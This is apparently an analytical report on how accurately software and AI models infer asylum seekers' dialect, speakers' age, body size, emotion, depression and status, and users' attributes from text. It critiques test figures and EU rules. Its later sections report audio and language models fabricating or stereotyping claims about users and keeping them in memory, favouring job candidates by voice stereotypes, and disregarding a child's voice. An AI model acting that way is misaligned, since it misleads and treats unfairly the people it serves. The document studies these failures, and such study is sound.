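| November 2023 | Arabic: about 87% correct |

The government has given conflicting figures. In 2018 it reported 85% accuracy, but in 2022 it reported 80% for the same period. It also gave an error rate in 2017, then told members of parliament in 2022 and 2023 that no "error rate" in their sense existed, because the results were only clues. A result can be wrong even if officials treat it only as a clue.

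### What the recognition rate measures

In 2018 the German government said that the office had tested the software on several hundred Arabic recordings that language experts had validated and that weren't part of the model. Keeping test recordings separate is good practice, but the government did not say how many there were for each dialect or how closely they resembled recordings of asylum applicants. If there were 300 recordings, divided equally among five dialects, a result of 85% for one dialect would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

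The test also appears to measure whether the software picks the right dialect, not whether it helps officials judge a claim about origin. The published figures don't show whether the percentages in the software's reports are calibrated, so an official can't tell whether "85% Gulf" is right 85% of the time.

In the first half of 2023 the office used the software 22,947 times, and 19% of the reports did not support what the applicant had said. How many of those reports correctly flagged a false statement depends on the base rate of false statements among applicants, as well as on the software's error rates, so 19% is not a reliable estimate of the share of applicants who were lying.

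Suppose instead that the software wrongly contradicts 13% of truthful applicants and catches every false claim. If 190 of 1,000 reports contradict the applicant, then about 69 applicants gave a false origin and 931 a true one. The software would flag all 69, along with 121 truthful people, so nearly two-thirds of the contradictions would be mistakes. The real share could be lower, because picking the wrong dialect doesn't always contradict the applicant's story. It could also be higher, if the software does worse on real applicants than in the office's tests.

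Results also differed greatly by nationality. This table shows the share of reports that did not support the applicant's statements:

| Recorded nationality | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Algeria | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| Syria | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Egypt | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Sudan | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | 8.7% | 72.2% |

The rate for Yemenis rose more than eightfold. The percentages are consistent with as few as 23 Yemenis in 2021 and 18 in 2022, so the samples may have been tiny. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for a change from 2 in 23 to 13 in 18. The German government reported that the office first trained the Arabic models in 2021, which may have changed how the software classified Yemeni speech. The applicants may also have been different, or officials may have changed how they interpreted the reports.

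Neither Yemeni nor Sudanese Arabic has its own model. The software can report "other dialect", but if it assigns a Sudanese speaker to Egyptian Arabic, an official may think the result contradicts the speaker's stated origin. The Syrian figure is also hard to interpret. Some applicants may have lied about coming from Syria, but the software may also have misclassified people from eastern Syria, whose dialects are close to Iraqi Arabic. The office would need to know where these applicants really came from to tell errors from false claims.

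### How officials use the result

Officials normally receive the result before the asylum hearing, where they can question the applicant about any contradiction. The German government says the result has no value as proof, either for or against a claim. The final decision is supposed to depend on all the evidence.

The software may have more influence than this suggests. In 2018 the German government also praised it because dialect is often the only indication of origin apart from the applicant's own account. In such cases, the software's result can easily decide whether an official believes the applicant. The government could settle this by publishing how often officials reject similar claims with and without a report that contradicts the applicant, but it said in 2018 that it had no information on how many negative results led to rejections.

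A human expert could provide a second opinion. The German government said in 2017 that an expert's report carried more weight than the software, but that a contradiction did not automatically lead the office to order such a report. By 2022 these reports were available only in exceptional cases. The office hadn't counted how often the experts and the software agreed, which would have been an easy, though imperfect, check on both.

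Members of parliament obtained one report based on only 25.7 seconds of speech, although the office's instructions called for at least two minutes. The German government replied that it did not have the report, but acknowledged that short recordings were a known source of error. It dismissed concerns about how language ability changes over a lifetime because the software focuses on phonetics. But pronunciation also changes over a lifetime, as Elizabeth II's vowels did.

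In *Where Are You Really From?*, Juliane Beck adds that people from border regions and speakers of minority dialects are likely to get less reliable results. Officials may also find these people's origin the hardest to judge without software. Applicants can object to a result at the hearing, but they don't learn how the software reached it. Beck reports that no court cases about the software were pending in June 2026.

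In *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, the journalist Mrkaja (2025) described the office's digital tools as expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful. The dialect software cost about €3.8 million from 2017 to 2021. The government counts savings on expert reports as a benefit, but they are only a benefit if the cheaper method doesn't make too many mistakes.

An independent evaluation of the software has been slow to appear. In 2017 the government planned to involve scientists the following year, but at the end of 2018 it was still planning to, and in 2022 it was preparing to bring in a university. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the software in 2024, but Verfassungsblog reported in June 2026 that the results had not been published. The software was still in use for five Arabic dialects, Dari and Persian, with a claimed accuracy of up to 85%.

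That month Germany's interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) drafted a law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), that would let migration authorities use applicants' personal data to train, validate and test AI systems. This could make realistic testing easier. The draft requires authorities to prevent discriminatory algorithms, but its provisions don't set a minimum accuracy or require authorities to publish test results.

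### Age

Researchers often report a correlation between estimated and true ages, but an investigator needs to know how many years off an estimate might be.

In 2018 Pegah Ghahremani and colleagues used a neural network to estimate age from telephone speech, with an average error of about 4.9 years. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of estimates are within 12 years of the true age, so an estimate of 40 would mean the speaker is probably between 28 and 52. Human listeners in published experiments are typically off by seven to ten years. With an average error of nine years, the range for the same estimate would be 18 to 62.

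How much an age estimate improves on a simple guess depends on the speakers' age range. If speakers are spread evenly between 20 and 80, always guessing 50 gives an average error of 15 years. A system with an average error of five years is a large improvement on that, and even an error of nine is useful. If speakers are spread evenly between 20 and 40, always guessing 30 gives an average error of only five years. A system with a five-year error would then be no better than guessing, although its error would probably be smaller in this narrower group.

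Age is harder to estimate from short recordings. Shareef Babu Kalluri and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network on clips of about 2.5 seconds from TIMIT, a standard collection of American speech. Its root-mean-square error, a measure that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 7.6 years for men and 8.6 for women. Most TIMIT speakers are in their twenties or thirties, so guessing the average age for every speaker would be fairly close.

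None of these methods could reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, a distinction that can matter in an asylum case. Audio language models that guess a speaker's age are also worth comparing with a simple guess, as is software that infers age from chats.

### Height and weight

The voice carries very little information about body size among adults of the same sex, although formants depend partly on the length of the vocal tract. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Katarzyna Pisanski and colleagues found that estimates of vocal-tract length from formants explained at most 10% of the variation in height and weight, and that pitch explained less than 2%.

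If a measurement has a correlation of r with height, the typical error that remains is:

remaining error = standard deviation × √(1 − r²)

Explaining 10% of the variation means that r² is 0.1, so r is about 0.32. The square root of 0.9 is about 0.95, which means that the measurement reduces the typical error by only 5%. The table applies this to an illustrative group of men whose heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres and whose weights have one of 15 kilograms:

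| Method | Typical height error | Typical weight error |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average | 7.0 cm | 15.0 kg |
| Use pitch (2% explained) | 6.9 cm | 14.8 kg |
| Use formants (10% explained) | 6.6 cm | 14.2 kg |

Even with the best formant measurement, the 95% range for a speaker's height is about 13 centimetres either way, compared with nearly 14 for guessing the average height. For weight, the range is about 28 kilograms either way, compared with 29 for guessing the average.

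Neural networks have not done much better on height. The system that Kalluri and colleagues tested had a root-mean-square error of 6.85 centimetres for men and 6.29 for women. Heights within each sex typically have a standard deviation of 6.5 to 7 centimetres, so the network was at most a few millimetres more accurate than guessing the average height for the speaker's sex.

In the 1970s and 1980s, Norman Lass and colleagues reported that listeners could estimate height and weight accurately from speech. But they compared the listeners' average estimates with the speakers' average measurements. Listeners who guessed 178 centimetres for every man would pass that test if the men's average height was 178, even if they couldn't tell a short man from a tall one. When Julio González reanalysed the data in 2003, he found at most a weak relationship between the estimates and the sizes of individual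 speakers.

In a 2002 experiment by Robert Krauss and colleagues, people who heard a voice estimated the speaker's height almost as well as people who saw a photograph, with average errors that differed by less than half an inch. Both groups could have had similar errors by guessing close to the average height, so the small difference is not strong evidence that a voice reveals height.

Testing a system on men and women together can make it look much more accurate than it is. Consider a system that only recognises a speaker's sex and guesses the average height for that sex. If men are 13 centimetres taller than women on average, and heights within each sex have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, its guesses will have a correlation of about 0.68 with true height, even though it guesses the same height for every man.

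## Software that infers emotion, illness and status from audio, 2016 to 2026

Developers now train software to infer from audio whether a speaker is sad, depressed or upper-class. None of these traits can be checked as simply as height, which can be measured with a tape. What the software learns depends on where its training labels come from.

### How a trait classifier learns

Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, trained classifiers for gender, age group, accent and profession. Their method is fairly typical:

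1. They took about 1.09 million YouTube recordings of 5,994 celebrities and labelled the speakers, mostly with information from Wikipedia.
2. An existing speaker-comparison network turned each recording into an embedding of 192 numbers.
3. For each trait, a small neural network learned to turn the embedding into a probability for every possible answer. Training adjusted the network until it gave high probabilities to the labelled answers.
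4. The researchers tested the classifiers on 118 other speakers. Where they had several recordings of a person, they averaged the probabilities and chose the highest.

| Trait | Random guessing | One recording | All of a speaker's recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Age (3 groups) | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Accent (29 groups) | 39% | 64% | 75% |
| Profession (6 groups) | 42% | 53% | 60% |

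The random guesser in this table picks larger groups more often. For it to be right about age 71% of the time, one group must have contained roughly 82% of the cases. Always choosing that group would do about as well as the classifier, so the classifier's 83% is much less impressive than it looks.

The accent result has a different problem, because Rahman and colleagues used nationality as a stand-in for accent. The classifier learned to predict the nationality listed for a person on Wikipedia, which may not match their accent.

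Even the gender classifier was less accurate on unfamiliar audio. When the researchers altered the test recordings with four anonymisation programs, its accuracy fell to between 47% and 80%.

### What each kind of label supports

| Source of the labels | What high accuracy would show |
|---|---|
| Instructions to actors | The software recognises how actors perform an emotion |
| Listeners' ratings | It predicts how a voice sounds to people |
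| Questionnaires | It predicts what people report about themselves |
| Clinical interviews | It predicts a clinician's judgement |
| Public records | It predicts what the record says |
| Another model | It agrees with the other model |

Researchers sometimes claim more than their labels support. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, wanted to test whether audio models could infer personality, but found no recordings with personality labels. Their preliminary study tested emotion recognition instead, using recordings of 24 people performing eight emotions. The same actor can perform anger and calm a minute apart, so success at this task is very weak evidence that a model can infer personality.

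For part of the main benchmark, three annotators labelled characters in television dramas. The annotators had watched the complete series, so they may well have been right about a character's income or social class. But the voice belongs to an actor, and a model could score well by learning how actors portray rich and poor people.

Using listeners' ratings as labels avoids the gap between what an actor feels and what the role calls for, but researchers still have to decide what to do when listeners disagree. If two hear anger, two hear sadness and one hears nothing in particular, a majority rule produces no label. Dropping such clips makes a test easier than judging emotion in ordinary conversation. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* lets a clip have more than one emotion. In a test with four emotions, it counts an emotion as present if it receives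 more than a quarter of the total weight.

Labels from another model take the least work to collect, but they are the hardest to interpret. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) released a collection of podcast transcripts from more than 12,500 speakers in *SPARC*, to test how much a transcript reveals about the speaker. They needed each speaker's age, sex and accent, which podcasts rarely provide, so they used labels from models that had analysed the audio. One of their two source collections came with age and sex labels, but those were model predictions too.

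To check the labels, three people listened to 50 recordings for each trait. The models agreed with the majority of listeners on sex in 98% of recordings, on accent in 88% and on age group in 64%. With only 50 recordings, the true agreement on age could plausibly be from 50% to 76%. The listeners agreed with each other about age in only 60% to 76% of recordings.

This check can't establish the speakers' actual ages, because the listeners didn't know them. Tsaprazlis and colleagues acknowledge this and call the labels proxies.

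Label errors also compound in SPARC because it tests systems on whether two speakers share a trait. If the listeners were always right about accent, which has two groups in SPARC, and the model's errors were independent, both labels would be right in 0.88 × 0.88 = 77% of pairs. Both would be wrong in another 1%, but they would still correctly show whether the accents match. A perfect system would therefore appear to be right only about 79% of the time.

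Every system the team tested on transcripts performed close to chance at inferring age. Transcripts may contain little information about age, or the age labels may be too unreliable to show how much the transcripts contain.

### Emotion recognition on unfamiliar recordings

Emotion software often does much worse on a collection of recordings it wasn't trained on. *SETEAB* (2026) compared four systems on four widely used collections, training each system on one collection and testing it on another. The best system averaged 37.5% accuracy across the 12 combinations. With four equally common emotions, guessing would give 25%.

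*M4SER* (2025) reports much better results for a system that analyses words as well as sound. After training on clips from a television comedy, it averaged 75.9% accuracy across four emotions in a collection of acted conversations, compared with 33.9% for an earlier system. But the researchers left out surprise, fear and disgust, and used 30% of the acted conversations to tune the systems. A company that installs emotion software in a call centre may have no labelled calls to tune it with. The speakers in both collections were actors, so the test doesn't show how well the system would work on people who aren't performing.

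Adding more acted speech to the training data may not help much. In *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), adding recordings of 91 actors roughly doubled the training data but raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. The system also confused emotional speech with neutral speech more often, possibly because it had learned to associate emotion with theatrical delivery.

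Audio language models, which take sound and text as input and answer in words, also have trouble with emotion. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight versions of these models whether a speaker sounded angry or neutral. Gemini 3 Pro was correct 64% of the time, and the other seven were below 50%. Human annotators recognised the emotion in 91% of the clips they reviewed.

The clips were probably easier to classify than ordinary speech, because the researchers generated them with a speech synthesiser and used another model to discard angry samples that sounded too calm. The clips also appear to have contained almost only angry speech, since one model scored 6% on a question with two possible answers. The scores therefore measure how often a model detects anger in angry speech, but not how often it mislabels calm speech as angry.

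### Depression detection

A 2016 research competition helped make DAIC-WOZ, a set of recorded interviews, a standard test for depression detection. An animated character, controlled by a person in another room, conducted the interviews, and the set includes each participant's score on a depression questionnaire. Maran, Braquehais and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression*, found that 35 of 105 studies used DAIC-WOZ. Those 35 studies relied on the same interviews, so the 105 studies' results are not all independent evidence that the method works.

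Many of these studies tried several algorithms, so Maran and colleagues averaged the best and worst results separately:

| Measure | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 66% |
| Depressed people correctly flagged | 84% | 63% |
| Other people correctly cleared | 83% | 60% |

Picking the best results after testing probably makes them look too good. Taken at face value, the best results imply a likelihood ratio of 0.84/0.17, or about 4.9, for a positive result. The worst imply 0.63/0.40, or about 1.6.

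On average, 46% of the participants in these studies were depressed. At that base rate, about 81% of the people flagged by a system with the best results would be depressed. At the 3.8% rate estimated for the world's population, that share would fall to about 16%, or to 6% for a system with the worst results.

About half of the studies used a version of the PHQ questionnaire as ground truth. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) was stricter and accepted only labels that involved a clinician. It also excluded studies that put segments of the same person's speech in both the training and test data.

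That second rule matters because voices identify people so well. Suppose a depressed woman's interview is cut into 50 pieces, and 40 go into the training data. The model can classify the other ten correctly by recognising her voice, without learning anything about depression. Its accuracy would then fall sharply on speakers who weren't in the training data.

The review covered 37 evaluations from 34 studies. Only 32% of the evaluations tested a model on a separately collected dataset, and only three (8%) took place in a working clinic or community setting. Half had 118 or fewer participants. Researchers never fixed a model in advance and then tested it on new patients before learning their diagnoses. Such a test is the closest medical equivalent to validating a forensic system before comparing the recordings in a case.

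Models can also exploit the way an interview was conducted. In 2024 Sergio Burdisso and colleagues showed that models could detect depression in DAIC-WOZ from the interviewer's side of the conversation. The models had learned to focus on questions about past mental health problems, because those questions indicated which participants were depressed. Such a model would not be able to detect depression if every patient were asked the same questions.

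Systems that analyse people's words have a similar record. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found an average accuracy of 80%. Fewer studies reported balanced accuracy, which gives depressed and non-depressed people equal weight, and in those it averaged 71%.

Companies have begun to test their products in ordinary healthcare. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) evaluated a commercial model in a large US health organisation. They describe most earlier research as small studies in highly controlled settings. Ordinary healthcare is a better setting for a test, but the research team included staff from the model's developer and the health organisation, so an independent evaluation would still be valuable.

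### What audio language models infer about speakers

A user of an audio language model can upload a recording and ask how much the speaker earns, without training a separate classifier. In *HearSay Benchmark* (January 2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues tested 13 of these models on eight traits with 22,064 clips. They told each model that it was a "Forensic Vocal Profiler" and should ignore what the speaker said.

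Many of the labels came from biographies of people who had given public lectures. A language model extracted the traits, and human reviewers checked them against the biographies. The researchers discarded any trait that the model had deduced rather than found stated explicitly. But such biographies rarely mention income or social class, and the paper doesn't explain what counted as an explicit statement of either.

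The results below count a refusal as a wrong answer. The chance levels for age and accent assume that the paper's examples cover all the groups. The averages are for the nine models the paper classes as open-source, and the last column is for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio.

| Trait | Chance | Average of nine models | Best of 13 models | GPT-4o-Audio refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 93% | 96% | 63% |
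| Age | about 25% | 31% | 50% | 26% |
| Accent | about 14% | 26% | 54% | 54% |
| Weight | 25% | 25% | 44% | 100% |
| Health | 50% | 43% | 50% | 20% |
| Education | 25% | 15% | 58% | 65% |
| Income | 33% | 26% | 61% | 94% |
| Social class | 33% | 27% | 47% | 49% |

These models can clearly detect gender, and some can detect accent. The health result is no evidence that they can detect illness. The health clips were also coughs, laughs, sighs and similar sounds, so the test did not measure whether the models can detect illness from conversation.

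The high scores for education and income are harder to interpret. HearSay also tested the models on empty audio to find out which answers they gave by default. For traits such as income, MERaLiON gave nearly the same mix of answers with and without a real recording, yet its 52% accuracy on income was the second highest. If a model can score 52% while making little use of the voice, 33% is too low a baseline. The best model on income, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, did seem to respond to the audio, but it scored only 8% on social class. A score that far below chance suggests a strong bias toward a wrong answer.

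*VoxSafeBench*, released in April 2026, tested eight model versions on 2,345 of the HearSay clips and calculated accuracy only for the questions that a model answered. The best scores were 45% for education, 52% for income, 51% for social class and 42% for weight. All eight versions scored below 50% on health, and refusals can't explain those poor results because the accuracy figures exclude them.

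Neither benchmark reports how well people can judge income, education or class from these recordings. *VoxSafeBench* compares models with people on two easier tasks, using mostly synthetic speech. The best model assigned speakers to the correct one of three age groups 76% of the time, compared with 95% for people. It distinguished native from non-native accents 90% of the time, compared with 98.5% for people.

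### The transcript-only control

To test whether the models were using what people said, HearSay gave the models only transcripts. Even the best scores fell well below both the audio results and random guessing. HearSay concluded that the models' inferences came solely from the voice.

That conclusion is too strong. A model forced to guess without any information should score near chance. Scores well below chance probably mean that the models often declined to answer, which HearSay counts as an error. The control therefore shows that the models rarely answered correctly from transcripts, but the transcripts may still have contained clues, since language models can infer some traits from text alone.

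A transcript also leaves out the rest of the recording, such as room echo, microphone quality and applause. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a "formal, academic setting" as one reason for guessing that the speaker had a doctorate. A better control would have people with different levels of education read the same text in the same room, and require the models to choose an answer every time.

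### Refusing to infer a trait

GPT-4o-Audio's high refusal rates reflect a policy that OpenAI described in its GPT-4o system card in August 2024. The company distinguished two kinds of request:

- **Ungrounded inference** means inferring something that the audio alone couldn't establish. OpenAI's examples include race, occupation, socioeconomic status, religious beliefs, personality, intelligence and gender. It trained the model to refuse these requests.
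- **Sensitive trait attribution** means inferring something that the audio could plausibly establish, such as accent or nationality. The model was supposed to answer cautiously, for example by saying that the speaker sounds British.

OpenAI reported that the model followed this policy in 84% of test cases, up from 60% for an early version. These figures measure how often the model refused or answered as intended, not how often its answers were correct.

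The distinction is useful because it requires deciding what a recording can support before considering how confident a model is. But some of the examples are doubtful. Models get gender right more than 90% of the time, although a voice can't show how someone identifies. Privacy and the risk of discrimination may be good reasons to refuse a question about gender, but they don't show that the evidence is lacking. Nationality is on the permitted list, even though dialect areas cross borders.

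GPT-4o-Audio also applied the policy unevenly. It refused 94% of HearSay's questions about income but only 49% of those about social class, which is just as hard to establish from a voice. In *VoxSafeBench* it refused 98% of the questions about income and 17% of those about social class. It still refused 45% of all the questions there about the five traits, far more than any of the other seven model versions. One of those refused 17%, and the other six refused less than 5%. OpenAI deprecated the model before the researchers had finished their follow-up tests, so these figures may not describe OpenAI's current products.

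Adding a short privacy instruction can make other models more cautious. When HearSay told six models to avoid speculating about sensitive traits, their average refusal rate rose from 28% to almost 100% for income but stayed at about 1% for gender.

A refusal only stops a model from stating the trait. Another part of *VoxSafeBench* had models choose between two job candidates who read the same script in different voices. For jobs mostly held by women, the share of Gemini 3 Flash's English answers that matched the stereotype was 45 percentage points higher than the share that went against it. Some of the bias in these tests came from the pressure to choose. Adding an explicit neutral option raised the average share of neutral answers from 3% to 14%, but most answers still favoured one candidate.

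Qwen3-Omni recognised a child's voice 90% of the time when asked directly, but took it into account in only 0.5% of its answers to children's questions about things like power tools. So a test that asks a model to name a trait can't show whether the trait affects its other answers.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also prohibit customers from using its services to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, or to classify people by biometric data in order to infer sensitive attributes. The wording closely follows European law.

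### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which can include a recording of someone's voice but not the text of an email. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission explained that a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger. The ban doesn't prevent call centres from using it to track customers' anger.

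The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly. An employer can't rely on it to screen staff for burnout or depression, even if the software is accurate. The exception can cover a doctor who uses similar software to help diagnose a patient.

Another ban that took effect the same day covers biometric categorisation, the use of biometric data to assign people to groups. It prohibits systems that do this to infer someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not list age, health or income.

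Many permitted uses of emotion recognition, and of biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected traits, count as "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems will have to use suitable test data and state how accurate their systems are. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for these uses. A separate duty to tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is analysing them, which has exceptions for law enforcement, still applies from 2 August 2026.

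The Act's preamble cites limited reliability and poor generalisation as reasons for concern about emotion recognition, which fits the results on unfamiliar recordings. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy for high-risk systems, and providers that follow approved technical standards can assess their own products without an outside examiner.

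## Language models that infer user attributes from text, 2023 to 2026

Text carries no pitch or accent, but its words and topics can still reveal a good deal about the writer. A general-purpose language model can infer user attributes without special training if someone pastes in the text and asks. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who complained online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer was from Melbourne, where drivers often make this unusual manoeuvre.

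The researchers tested nine models on 520 public Reddit profiles, which contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They asked the models to infer eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The best model was right about 85% of the time with one guess and 95% with three. Anonymisation software removed personal details but left many clues, such as regional slang.

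All nine models are now badly out of date, but the study's ground truth is still worth examining. Reddit doesn't publish its users' ages or incomes, and existing datasets with known answers mostly covered only age and gender. The researchers therefore read the profiles and inferred the answers themselves. They rated their certainty in each answer and used those ratings to select the labels for the main test. They could see which forum each comment came from, which the models couldn't, and could search the web in difficult cases.

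The 85% therefore measures how often a model agreed with a careful, better-informed reader. If the reader and the model both assume an engineer is a man, the model's answer counts as correct even if the engineer is a woman.

The score also covers only attributes for which a reader found a clue. Eight attributes for each of 520 profiles make 4,160 possible labels, and the dataset has 1,184 of them, or 28%. For the other 72%, the best answer may have been to abstain, but the test couldn't measure whether a model would abstain or guess.

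### Donated ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better ground truth because they could ask the writers. They used a crowdwork platform to recruit people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who agreed to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, and the main analysis covered 1,057 of them. Participants gave their age and country of residence in a survey, and the platform's records listed them as male or female.

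About 34.5% of the donors' 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work or education. To test what a model could infer without direct statements, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, to remove messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used the same model to predict each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

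It isn't clear how thorough this cleaning was. The paper's introduction describes removing the names of places and organisations as well, but its methods section describes using those names only to audit what people disclosed. If the names stayed in, a question about buses in Lagos could have revealed the user's country.

The table compares the model with two simpler methods, using a score called weighted F1, on which 1 is perfect.

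| Attribute | Always choosing the largest group | Classifier using word and style features | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model did far better than the simpler methods on country and clearly better on gender. On age it barely beat the classifier, although only the classifier had learned from other people in the study. Age was also the trait that every system in SPARC failed to infer from podcast transcripts.

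The model needed little text to guess gender. It was right about 73% of users after the first 5% of each history and 76% after the whole history. Accuracy for country rose more, from 59% to 81%, but for Brazilians it fell from 94% after a quarter of their messages to 81% after all of them.

Its answers about age were also unstable. Accuracy was 52% with the first 60% of each history, 43% with the first 65%, and 53% with the first 70%. For at least 94 people, the model's answer therefore changed from correct to wrong when it read 65% of their history instead of 60%.

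### What an average F1 score hides

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of people given a label who really belong to that group, and recall is the share of the group who receive the label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model labelled 237 people as women, and 181 of them were, so its precision was 76%. The study included 360 women, so its recall was 181/360, or 50%. Its F1 was 0.61. Of the 179 women it missed, the model labelled 165 as men and gave no usable answer for the other 14. It therefore labelled 46% of all the women as men, slightly less than the half given in Zaman and Garimella's summary.

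These are the results for each group:

| Group | People | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Men | 697 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | 205 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| India | 456 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
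| Nigeria | 206 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

A weighted average counts each group in proportion to its size. Men outnumbered women almost two to one, so the model's good results for men pulled the gender score up to 0.76. The model correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over, but that group made up less than 6% of the participants. Raising the group's F1 from 0 to a perfect 1 would add only about 0.06 to the weighted average for age.

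An unweighted average, which counts every group equally, reveals more of the problem. It lowers the age score from 0.51 to 0.38 but the gender score only from 0.76 to 0.72, and readers could not tell from 0.72 that the model missed half the women. The only reliable way to find such failures is to report results for each group.

The model labeled 50% of women and 8% of men "female", so women were about six times as likely as men to get that label. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, was only about two for the "male" label, which the model gave to 89% of men and 46% of women. The "male" label was right 79% of the time largely because two-thirds of the participants were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the same error rates would make it right 66% of the time.

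The country score only partly reflects a different kind of error. The model could name any country, and it placed 98 people in the United States and 15 in the United Kingdom, although none of them lived there. Those answers lowered recall for the true countries. But the study had no American or British participants, so the average leaves out precision for those two countries, which would have been zero. Accuracy was 81%, below the F1 of 0.86. The score also depends on the relevant population, since writing in Portuguese distinguishes Brazilians from the other three groups but wouldn't distinguish them from people in Portugal.

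The paper's introduction overstates this error. It reports that the model mistook about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. That would be around 140 people, but the model gave only 113 participants either label. The model also labelled about 60 people from other countries as Indian, and many of them were presumably Pakistani.

### Stereotypes in the model's explanations

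The model gave a short reason for each answer. The researchers analysed 600 of these reasons and found four recurring assumptions: that technical topics suggest a man, that technical skill suggests a Westerner, that fluent English suggests an American, and that an interest in current things suggests a young person. For example, the model put users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger age brackets.

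A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so this analysis doesn't prove that the stereotypes caused the errors, although the pattern of errors fits them. A further test would be to check whether the model's error rate was higher for women who discussed programming than for women who didn't.

Self-reported ground truth matters here, because readers who inferred the labels, as with the Reddit profiles, might have shared some of these assumptions.

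A smaller group of 212 Indian participants also donated their Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and voting preference, while Google searches were best for gender and income, and YouTube searches were best for religion. The model didn't identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over as belonging to that age group from any of these sources, which suggests that the failure comes more from the model than from ChatGPT histories.

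The study has only 59 participants aged 45 or over, so the true success rate for this group could be as high as about 6% even though the study found no successes. Crowdworkers also tend to be younger and more comfortable with technology than the general population. Llama 3.3 was the largest and most accurate of the four models the researchers considered, but newer models may well do better. Some commercial models may refuse to answer.

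### Claims that go beyond what the user said

A chatbot that remembers its users may also make assumptions about them, even if nobody asks it to build a profile. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested whether such assumptions follow from what the user has said. Their benchmark, MirageBench, contains 150 invented people. For each one, a model received three facts (for example, that the person was a software engineer, had gone rock climbing and owned a cat) and then performed six personalised tasks.

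Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as judge. It picked out every claim about the user and sorted it into one of four categories:

- **Grounded** claims restate one of the three facts.
- **Reasonable** claims go one common-sense step further.
- **Stereotyped** claims rely on a group the person belongs to, such as the idea that a software engineer's home has a modern design.
- **Fabricated** claims have no basis in the facts.

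Sun and colleagues count stereotyped and fabricated claims as "over-inference". Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, the over-inference rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. Fabrication was about three times as common as stereotyping.

The task made a large difference:

| Task | Claims beyond the evidence |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 58% |
| Write a recommendation letter | 48% |
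| Say what stresses the user most | 40% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 39% |
| Write a dating profile | 29% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 27% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The instructions told the models to be specific and personalised, and a person who asks a chatbot to describe their home is inviting a guess. The judge also counted claims implied by the task, such as that someone who asked for a weekend itinerary was planning a trip. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. Counting only incorrect claims may be a more lenient standard, since an unsupported guess can still be correct, but the models were evidently much more careful when explicitly asked to make inferences.

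Guesses matter more if a chatbot stores them and later treats them as facts. In a small pilot with two invented people, the models updated a memory file over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's file grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The instructions encouraged this by telling the models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. But Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because of a contradiction. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" on file after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

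### Why self-audits can't rank models

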